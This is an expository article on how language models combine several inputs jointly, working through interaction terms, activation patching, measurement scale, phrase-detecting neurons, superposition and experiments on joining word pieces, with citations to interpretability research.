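# How common conjunctive feature computation is in language models

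## What it means for an output to need several inputs at once

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Many of its outputs depend on more than one part of the passage. For example, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but its answer changes if "France" becomes "Spain" or "capital" becomes "currency". A network can produce such an output through conjunctive feature computation, which combines inputs like a logical AND, so that the effect appears only when all of them are present. It can also add the inputs' separate effects. "Capital" could push the model towards the names of capital cities while "France" independently pushes it towards French things, and "Paris" would be the most likely answer because it fits both.

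The difference matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of that work describes a computation as a sum of separate contributions. This description loses little if conjunctions are rare or weak, but if they are common, a researcher can identify the right inputs and still be wrong about how they combine.

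### Where a transformer adds and where it does not

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a running sum. Each token's position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers below. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

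Each attention layer has several heads, which take information from the stream at earlier positions and write it into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs add. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a negative constant, a ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds the constant's absolute value.

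A plain sum cannot compute an AND, so any joint effects in a model must arise where it does something other than add. One such place is the threshold of the neurons. Another is attention, because how much a head at one position takes from another depends on a product of two vectors, one from each position, so the effect needs a match between them. Elhage and colleagues argue that a model with a single attention layer and no neurons amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of patterns "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the present token B together change the score of C. A model with no layers sees only the present token, so the best it can learn is that, for example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer is also nonlinear, as is the softmax at the end.

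Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers describe networks in terms of features instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the usual definition of a feature as a direction in activation space (the space of all values that a layer's numbers can take) that corresponds to an interpretable concept. The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. To separate the features, researchers train auxiliary networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, and a transcoder does the job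 of an MLP layer using sparse features in place of neurons. This approach relies on the idea that concepts are directions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the extent to which this is true as an open question.

### Shares of an output

A first-order attribution assigns each input one number for its contribution to an output and has no terms for pairs or larger groups of inputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) starts from the linear case, where the correct attribution is undisputed. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its actual value and a baseline value, and the contributions add up exactly to the change in the output. This property is called completeness, and people who design attribution methods for nonlinear models try to keep it.

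A linear circuit account extends the idea to a whole computation. It is a graph whose nodes are features (or neurons, or heads) and whose edges are separate contributions that can be summed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the most developed version, the attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt. The edge from one feature to another equals the source feature's activation times a weight. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its total input because the method fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. The feature's threshold is then applied to this total.

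One can see what such an account keeps and what it drops on a network with a single neuron.

### One neuron with two inputs

A neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) acts as an AND when each input is 1 if a particular property of the text is present and 0 if it is absent. If both properties are present, the inputs sum to 2 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If at most one is present, the sum is no more than 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so the neuron outputs 0.

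The interaction term measures this. It is the output with both inputs, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. The output with neither is added back because the two subtractions remove it twice, when it should be removed only once. Here the term is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. With a threshold of zero, the neuron becomes an adder, ReLU(x1 + x2), and its interaction term is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. An OR needs a cap on the output, so that the second input adds nothing once the first is present, and a pair of neurons can provide that cap.

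| | AND: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) | Adder: ReLU(x1 + x2) | OR: ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss from removing one input | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, for each input | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing x1 from the AND neuron lowers its output by 0.5, to zero, and so does removing x2. These losses sum to 1, twice the output, so they can't be each input's share of it. Gradient times input takes less computation and doesn't require removing inputs. It multiplies each input by the rate at which the output rises with that input at the current values. Above its threshold, the AND neuron has a slope of 1 in both inputs, so each input scores 1, and the scores sum to four times the output. The adder's inputs also score 1 each, so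 these scores alone can't distinguish the two neurons.

The missing 1.5 is the threshold. An attribution graph would show the neuron the same way, with two incoming edges of 1 each. A reader would need to know the threshold to work out that neither edge exceeds it alone.

Better attribution methods repair the sum without repairing the problem. Integrated gradients, the method that Butler and colleagues build on, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For the AND neuron, with both inputs starting from 0, the slope is zero for the first three quarters of the way and 1 for the last quarter, so each input gets 0.25. The shares sum to 0.5, as completeness demands. But the plain sum 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 also gets 0.25 and 0.25, and it has no conjunction in it. Butler and colleagues make the general point that interactions "cannot be detected from the attributions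 alone". Their remedy is to apply the attribution twice, which yields a score for every pair of inputs, and the scores for pairs of different inputs are zero whenever the function is additive. (They also warn against a confusion with correlation. Two words may nearly always occur together and still have purely additive effects on the output.)

Contributions that sum to the right output on one prompt are no evidence that the inputs are additive, because any output can be split into two equal parts. Whether the inputs are additive depends on the output when one or both of them are missing.

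The size of the interaction term is also not enough to identify an AND. As the neuron's threshold increases from 0, the term rises until the threshold reaches 1, where the term equals the whole output, then falls to 0 at a threshold of 2, where the neuron never fires. The term is 0.5 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 1.5, but the neuron with the lower threshold outputs 0.5 for one input and 1.5 for two, so it isn't a strict AND, which requires an output of about zero for each input alone. A negative term doesn't always mean an OR either. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) fires when x1 is present and x2 is absent, and its interaction term is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as that of the OR in the table.

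There is also a limit on which conjunctions one neuron can compute, which Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint. Suppose a neuron fires when its summed input exceeds a threshold, and it fires for both "Nobel" with "Peace" and "Pulitzer" with "Fiction". The crossed pairs, "Nobel" with "Fiction" and "Pulitzer" with "Peace", contain the same four words, so their total input equals that of the original pairs. At least one crossed pair must therefore also exceed the threshold. One neuron can fire for a single pair alone, but a list of unrelated pairs needs several neurons.

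### Breaking and restoring

Researchers can't directly read the formula a real model computes, so they find the inputs that matter by intervening. The standard technique is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one internal activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved value in place of the original, and looks at how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Noising inserts activations from an altered, or "corrupted", prompt into a run on the clean prompt, the one with the behaviour of interest, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising inserts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt to see what restores it.

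Noising and denoising give different results for the AND neuron, though not for an adder. Suppose the clean prompt has both inputs and the corrupted prompt has neither. Noising x1 alone leaves only x2, so the output drops from 0.5 to 0, and noising x2 alone does the same. The experimenter concludes that both inputs matter. Denoising x1 alone leaves the neuron below its threshold, so the output stays at 0, and the same happens with x2. The experimenter now concludes that neither input matters. The OR behaves the opposite way. Noising either input alone changes nothing, because the other is sufficient, while denoising either one restores the full output.

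The loss from noising x1 is the output with both inputs minus the output with x2 alone. The gain from denoising x1 is the output with x1 alone minus the output with neither. The loss minus the gain is exactly the interaction term, so the difference between the two experiments measures the joint effect, as long as the corrupted prompt lacks both inputs and the patch replaces only x1.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to classify the connections of a circuit (a subgraph of the network that carries out some task). Connections that matter only under noising are assigned to AND gates, those that matter only under denoising to OR gates, and those that matter under both to adders, although the resulting gate counts depend heavily on the search method. The paper also shows that a program can miss an input to an AND gate if it denoises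 the inputs one after another and leaves each one restored. Restoring x1 first has no effect, so the program discards x1 as irrelevant. Restoring x2 next has a large effect because x1 is already back, so the program records x2 as the only input. In the reverse order, it would have recorded x1. The three categories are also coarse. The neuron with a threshold of 0.5 loses 1 under noising and gains 0.5 under denoising, so it would probably be classified as an adder despite its interaction term.

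Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the mixture of the two to the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising single components identifies only the neuron's output. Restoring that output brings back "Prize" only because the patched value already contains the result of the earlier steps, so it doesn't show how the neuron came to fire. To find the inputs by denoising, the researcher has to restore two paths together, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron.

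Conjunctions are hard to find in practice, partly because searching over pairs of features takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features at each token position, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs. Most circuit searches also use noising alone, as Chen and colleagues observe, and noising finds the inputs of an AND without showing that the output needs them together.

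OR-like structure in real models is usually partial. For example, backup heads have little effect until an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job. In the case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head appeared to have about 30% of its true importance, which is still enough to notice.

### The scale of measurement

The outputs so far have been plain numbers, but a language model outputs logits, which are converted to probabilities and then to a choice of word. The interaction term can differ at each stage.

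Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and we measure the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. This difference is −4 with neither input, −1 with either input alone, and 2 with both. Each input adds 3 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction term is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + (−4) = 0. Nothing in the network has joined the two inputs, but the same results can look like an AND when measured differently. The corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 0.018, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.881, which roughly resemble an AND and give an interaction term of 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = 0.36. If the researcher scores only whether the right answer comes out on top, the results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which match an AND exactly.

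An additive pair can also look like an OR. If the logit starts at 0 instead of −4 and each input still adds 3, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.998. The interaction term is −0.41 because the first input leaves little room for the second to raise the probability. A researcher who works in probabilities may therefore report ANDs or ORs depending on the model's initial confidence.

Statisticians have long known that whether inputs interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences, for logarithms of risk and for odds ratios. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) gives a medical example, in which a treatment with the same effect on everybody's log-odds has different effects on their absolute risks. In interpretability, the usual advice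 is to work with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are, up to normalisation, a linear function of it. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In their patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and changes little elsewhere, while a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produces a large rise in probability.

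This is a good reason to prefer logits when studying how the network works. It is a weaker reason when studying what users will get, because users get words, and a threshold on words affects which ones they get. Either choice is defensible, but a figure for how often inputs act jointly means little unless the scale is stated. Where the choice matters below, the logit scale is the fairer test of a linear circuit account, since such accounts concern sums of logits and of the inputs to features.

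### Baselines, units and test cases

The interaction term also needs a value that stands for "absent", and researchers do not agree on one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the options in use as zero, the activation's average over a dataset, and its value on another input. The choice can determine whether the test detects an interaction. Suppose the two properties in the AND neuron are so common that each input averages 0.8, and this average stands for "absent". The output is 0.5 with both inputs at 1, 0.3 with one of them at 0.8, and 0.1 with both at 0.8. The interaction term is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0, because all four cases are above the threshold, where the neuron's output is linear. Using zeros would reveal the AND here, but the activation may never be zero in practice. Using the value from another prompt tends to reduce that problem.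 Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a secondary advantage and recommend the method mainly because it lets a researcher change some features while holding others fixed.

Whether a neuron computes an AND of two inputs also depends on its other inputs. Suppose we add a third input with weight 1.5, so that the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3 − 1.5). Without x3, it computes the same AND as before. When x3 is present, it cancels the −1.5, and the neuron simply adds x1 and x2. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, therefore define the interaction term of a pair of features relative to a background, meaning the set of other features present at the time, and average over many backgrounds.

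Whether an output needs several inputs also depends on the units used to describe them. The AND neuron needs two inputs if its input is described by x1 and x2, but if the same input is described by its sum and difference, the neuron only needs the sum to pass a threshold. Features are directions, and nothing in the residual stream makes x1 and x2 more real than their sum, so the second description is legitimate too. Ma and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on three language models. They randomly rotated the coordinates of the subspace spanned by a group of SAE features and measured the additivity residual, the share of behaviour that single effects leave unexplained. It was lower for the SAE's own features than for the rotated coordinates in all 18 comparisons. Coarser units can hide a conjunction altogether. If an SAE has learned a single feature for "Nobel Peace", that feature adds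 to the logit of "Prize" like any other, and the AND happens one step earlier, in whatever made the feature active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks more generally whether it is a problem if the learned features are compositions of the "true" ones.

A researcher can only detect dependence on inputs that the test prompts vary. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts locates the components that handle the person but misses those that handle "leader", which is the same in both. If some neuron needed both the person and the relation, this experiment would identify it as a component for persons. Measuring the interaction requires all four combinations of two people and two relations, and some of these may rarely occur in natural text.

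### Three claims about joint inputs

When people report that a model "combines" two inputs, they may mean that the answer depends on both, that some internal unit fires only when both are present, or that adding up their separate effects predicts the behaviour badly. None of these implies either of the others.

It is easy to show that an answer depends on two inputs, and this is true of nearly every interesting prompt. The additive logits above have this property, since the right answer wins only when both inputs are present. Ameisen and colleagues traced a plausible real case in an 18-layer model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path in their graph runs from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general, while another runs from the name and raises basketball. Suppressing either group of features greatly weakens the answer but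 affects the other group much less. The experiment supports two parallel paths, but determining whether their effects on the logit add exactly would also require suppressing both groups together.

Showing that a network contains a unit that fires only when both inputs are present requires evidence from its activations. Such a unit can exist and still hardly affect the output. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and a logit is 5·x1 + 5·x2 plus the output of an AND neuron that adds 0.5 when both are 1. The logit's values across the four cases are 0, 5, 5 and 10.5. The neuron computes a strict conjunction, but the best-fitting sum of separate effects for x1 and x2 still captures 99.9% of the variation.

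A sum of separate effects can fit a conjunction fairly well. The AND neuron outputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 over the four input combinations, and the closest sum predicts −0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. If the four combinations are equally common, that sum accounts for two thirds of the variation, leaving one third to the interaction. An additive model may therefore explain most of a behaviour that a conjunction produces. A bad fit doesn't establish that a neuron fires for two inputs together, either. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2), which fires for x1 only when x2 is absent, outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0 and leaves the same third unexplained.

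## Joining word pieces: sequence-detecting neurons and early layers

A language model's tokens often do not match words. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and breaks many others into pieces, and it splits a phrase such as "social security" into at least two tokens. The phrase means something that neither word means alone, so the model needs a representation that depends on both. Word pieces and fixed phrases are therefore a natural place to look for conjunctions. Only a few adjacent tokens matter, and the model joins them mostly in its early layers, where researchers have little prior computation to untangle.

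### Neurons that respond to phrases

The first reports came from models built to be easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with an activation function that makes the largest values in an MLP layer suppress the smaller ones. In blinded experiments, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. Many early-layer features dealt with words made of several tokens. The term detokenization also comes from this paper, according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), which cites its example of neurons responding to "Libertarian", a word that the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that the changed function may hide some features while exposing others, so these models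 are an uncertain guide to ordinary ones.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in ordinary models, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They picked 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", and left out pairs in which one word makes the other easy to guess. For each phrase XY, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in XY, 4,000 ending in X followed by some other word, and 4,000 ending in Y preceded by some other word. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the phrase from the activations of one or a few neurons at the last token. For each phrase, they found many single neurons that separated XY from the other two cases almost perfectly.

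This test comes close to the definition of a conjunction, but an adder can pass it too. The adder neuron from the previous section outputs 1 for one input and 2 for both, so a classifier can separate those cases without error by setting its cut-off at 1.5. A strict AND must also output about zero for each word alone, which a probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

The neurons were also less specific than the test suggested. Gurnee and colleagues found that they fired for many unrelated sequences in a much wider range of text. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". All of the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, so they were better at detecting their phrase than at firing only for it.

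The "social security" case shows how a model can still detect a phrase reliably with such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired for the phrase and mostly did not fire when either word appeared in other combinations. Each neuron also fired for other sequences, sometimes more strongly. But those other sequences differed across the three neurons, so only "social security" activated all three, and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. It helps that only one two-token sequence can end at any given position, so the model has to distinguish "social security" from "prime factors" but never has to detect both at once.

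Later layers can use this sum as a single direction. As with the "Nobel Peace" feature in the previous section, the dependence on both words arises one step earlier, in this case from the thresholds of the three neurons.

The weights provide better evidence for those thresholds. A model that packs many phrase detectors into few neurons should have large input weights and large negative biases (the constants each neuron adds to its weighted sum), and Gurnee and colleagues treated this combination as a sign of superposition. They multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found that the early layers differed strikingly from the rest, in the predicted direction. They therefore suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses far more superposition than the others.

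The large weights and negative biases also fit an AND. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, such a neuron outputs about −0.15 for one word and 0.35 for both, which separates the two cases poorly. With weights of 10 and a bias of −15, it outputs practically 0 for one word and 5 for both. The large weights widen the gap, and the large negative bias keeps the output near 0 when only one word is present. However, the comparison is between whole layers, and neurons that fire for one rare token also need a high threshold, so they could contribute to the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues also never removed the phrase neurons to see what the model lost. They did so only for other neurons, such as one that responds to French text.

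### Single tokens and sequences

Some neurons that look like phrase detectors may be detecting a single token, which requires no conjunction. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted both kinds of neuron in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron either outputs exactly zero or is active, and they recorded only whether each neuron was active. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for 95% of its activations and if, after they dropped any token that activated it less than 95% of the times it appeared, the remaining tokens still accounted for 95% of its activations.

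The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles", regardless of the preceding tokens. Each position holds only one token, so a neuron that fires for any of several tokens never requires two of them together.

Voita and colleagues applied a similar procedure to sequences of three tokens, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models have more neurons of this kind, and the number of sequences they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters. But the procedure doesn't check whether the earlier tokens matter. A neuron that fires for one rare token, whatever comes before it, will pass if that token appeared in fewer than 50 different contexts in the sample of just over 5 million tokens. Some of the trigram detectors may therefore only be detecting rare tokens. Gurnee and colleagues ruled this out in their test by including the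 same last word after a different first word as a contrast.

The count could also be too low. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues point out that these "dead" neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Conjunctions are likely examples of such patterns, because a combination is rarer than its parts. If two words each make up one token in 10,000 and occur independently, the pair appears about once in 100 million tokens. Real phrases are more common than that because their words tend to occur together, but many would still be missing from the sample.

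### More conjunctions than neurons

Superposition causes the larger undercount. Counting dedicated neurons finds only the conjunctions that have their own neuron, but a network can compute a conjunction without dedicating a neuron to it.

Computing every pairwise AND among 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons if each pair gets its own neuron. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* describes a method that uses fewer. Each neuron takes its input from a random subset of the features and has a bias that lets it fire only when at least two of them are present. The AND of two particular features comes from adding up the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

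An example shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. A neuron then has about 100 inputs, and it outputs their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. If only those two features are present, all the shared neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is present, the average is 0. If one is present with a third feature, only the 10 or so shared neurons that also connect to the third feature output 1, so the average is about 0.1, a tenth of the true signal. The network uses about a fiftieth of the neurons it would need if each pair had its own.

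The method depends on few features being present at once. In this example, each additional feature adds 0.1 to the false signal, so ten of them would make it as large as the true one. Two-word phrases easily meet this condition if the features are the identities of the current and previous tokens, because exactly two are present.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a more careful construction that needs even fewer neurons. Its one-layer MLP computes all pairwise ANDs of m features, up to a small error, with a number of neurons that grows roughly as m to the power 2/3 (ignoring logarithmic factors), even when the input features are themselves in superposition. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ output features takes at least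 on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. For 100,000 phrases, this is about a thousand neurons, up to a constant factor. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter version has about 8,000 neurons per layer, so using one neuron per phrase would fill 12 of its 16 layers, while the lower bound does not rule out fitting all the detectors in one layer.

These results show what a network could do, and the evidence that training finds such solutions comes from small networks. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* trained a toy model on the all-pairs task. The model learned to solve it, but with a different circuit from the random construction. In the learned circuit, every neuron contributed to every output. Adler and Shavit also mention later work that found one of their proposed mechanisms in small networks after ordinary training. In a language model, the "social security" neurons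 look like the same arrangement on a small scale. The arrangement also gets around the parallelogram constraint from the previous section, because the crossed pairs that wrongly activate a neuron differ from neuron to neuron and average out in the sum.

A count of dedicated phrase neurons is therefore close to a lower limit on the number of phrases a model detects, apart from the false positives among rare tokens, but it gives almost no information about the upper limit.

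### Splitting words that a model knows whole

Neuron counts can't show how a model combines the pieces of a word. The best-controlled experiments on this appeared in June 2026 in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which overrode the tokenizer to split words into pieces. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, normally receives "table" as one token, but it also accepts "ta" followed by "ble". It must then build a representation of the word from two tokens, which can be compared with the one it forms from the single token.

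Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream for the whole word, taken in the second-to-last layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Canonicity tracks the model's predictions fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, against 24% in the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changes the predictions, but splitting it into "advance" and "d" yields continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because the model treats the "d" as the beginning of "draft" or "diet".

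Busigin and Pinter used 8,933 words to build pairs of splits that share one piece and differ in the other, where one split succeeds and the other fails. They then copied single activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. A score of 0% means no movement, and 100% means the failed run now represents the successful word as well as the successful run does. Layers are numbered from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.

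| | Same last piece, different first piece | Same first piece, different last piece |
|---|---|---|
| Successful split | "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) |
| Failed split | "err" + "or" (0.48) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
| Gap closed by copying the Layer 1 attention output | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by copying an MLP output | 28% at most, in Layer 2 | 53%, in Layer 1 |

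When the first pieces differ, Layer 1 attention carries the information that the last position lacks, and copying components of Layer 0 has no effect. When the first pieces match, the attention output is nearly the same in both runs (average cosine similarity 0.95, compared with 0.74 between words with different first pieces), so copying it changes almost nothing. The runs then differ in the last piece itself, and this difference takes effect in the MLP. Busigin and Pinter conclude that Layer 1 attention first brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP then combines it with the piece already there.

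The controls support this location, since copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap, and copying an unrelated MLP output closed 12%. The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, agreement with the whole word's top prediction rose from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for a successful split. Patching layer 1 attention closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

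This design avoids the problem described in the previous section, where restoring one input of an AND has no effect because the other is still missing. Here, both splits contain the other piece. But each set of pairs varies only one piece, so together they show that each piece matters when the other is held fixed, which would also be true if the model simply added their contributions. Measuring the interaction would take all four combinations of two first pieces and two last pieces, such as "ch" and "h" with "air" and "at", which make "chair", "hair", "chat" and "hat". If the contributions simply added, the difference between the model's representations of "chair" and "hair" would equal the difference between "chat" and "hat", and the words' meanings give no reason to expect that. Busigin and Pinter report no such comparison, but successful splits reach a canonicity of about 0.95 across thousands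 of words whose meanings have little to do with their spelling. It is hard to see how a sum of fixed contributions could do this, so the pieces probably act jointly, although the argument is indirect.

### Three heads that do more together

Busigin and Pinter traced the attention signal to three heads in Layer 1. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum of the separate gains, a positive interaction between head 27 and the other two.

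The outputs of a layer's heads add, so the extra 15 points must arise after the heads, either in the thresholds of a later MLP, in another nonlinear step, or in the final cosine measure, which isn't additive either. The three carriers all bring information from the first piece, so their joint effect is not direct evidence that the two pieces of the word interact. Still, a threshold that three small signals pass together but one alone does not would produce this pattern.

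The vectors that the three heads write point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Nearly all of the heads' effect passes through the value vectors (the content that a head takes from the earlier position), while changing the attention pattern made a negligible difference. Busigin and Pinter describe the heads' contribution as a nudge, which the MLP then turns into a representation of the word.

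### Whether the joining is gradual

Busigin and Pinter go further and argue that the Layer 1 MLP, which performs this last step, does not work like a lookup table. In the common lookup-table view of MLP layers, each neuron's input weights form a key that matches a pattern, such as "social" followed by "security", and its output weights form the value that it adds to the stream when the key matches. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity was 0.78 with the output removed, rose smoothly to 0.95 at normal strength, and then declined. They found no step or plateau and took this to rule out discrete retrieval.

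The experiment can't support this conclusion, because it scales the output after the neurons have already fired or stayed silent. The AND neuron from the previous section, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), has a hard threshold and outputs 0.5 when both inputs are present. Multiplying that output by a factor gives half the factor, which is a straight line with no step. Any lookup table would pass the test in the same way. The smooth curve is evidence about the later layers, which respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's contribution rather than only when it exceeds a certain level. The contribution works best at about its normal size.

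Detecting a threshold would require scaling the neurons' inputs, such as the attention signal from the first piece. For the AND neuron, multiplying x1 by a factor leaves the output at 0 until the factor reaches 0.5, after which the output rises. Measuring a whole layer's output this way might still miss the thresholds, because a sum over thousands of neurons with different thresholds looks smooth, so a researcher would have to record individual neurons.

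Inputs can combine non-additively even when the output changes smoothly. The neurons in Llama 2 multiply two weighted sums of their input, one of which first passes through a soft threshold. The product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1 is an AND, with an interaction term of 1, and it rises smoothly as either input grows. Busigin and Pinter call the process a continuous transformation, which is compatible with a conjunction, and they don't claim that the pieces add. The best hint of a threshold in their results is the 15-point gain from the three heads acting together.

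The Layer 0 MLP also contributes. Removing it does about as much damage as removing the Layer 1 MLP, while removing any single MLP beyond Layer 3 does almost none.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join, but the number of layers grows slowly. Copying the residual stream at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. Each middle piece passes on information from the first piece during its own window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer later for each step along the word.

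These intermediate positions behave more like an OR than an AND. When Busigin and Pinter replaced one position's activations with those from the failed run, the loss was modest. When they replaced all the intermediate positions at once, canonicity in five-piece words fell by 21% at the worst layer, and the loss was 1.6 times the sum of the separate losses. The interaction term is negative because each position partly makes up for the others. The same task therefore has a positive interaction among the heads that bring the signal and a negative one among the routes the signal takes through longer words.

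The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, which span eight families and 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The MLP's contribution always peaked during or just after attention's transfer of information from the first piece. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives heads direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap in one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for every position took five to ten. By the end of Layer 1, GPT-J had closed 83% of the gap and GPT-2 XL only 2%. Busigin and Pinter suggest that heads with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in one step, but they haven't tested this. The analysis of individual heads and the scaling experiment cover only Llama 2.

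### What the weights of GPT-2 show about attention

Kamoda and colleagues studied the same process in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model. The inputs to the first attention layer are just token vectors plus position vectors, so the score that determines how much a head attends to an earlier position splits exactly into six terms, up to the normalisation. One of these terms, the token affinity, depends only on the pair of tokens, apart from that normalisation, so they could compute it from the weights for any pair.

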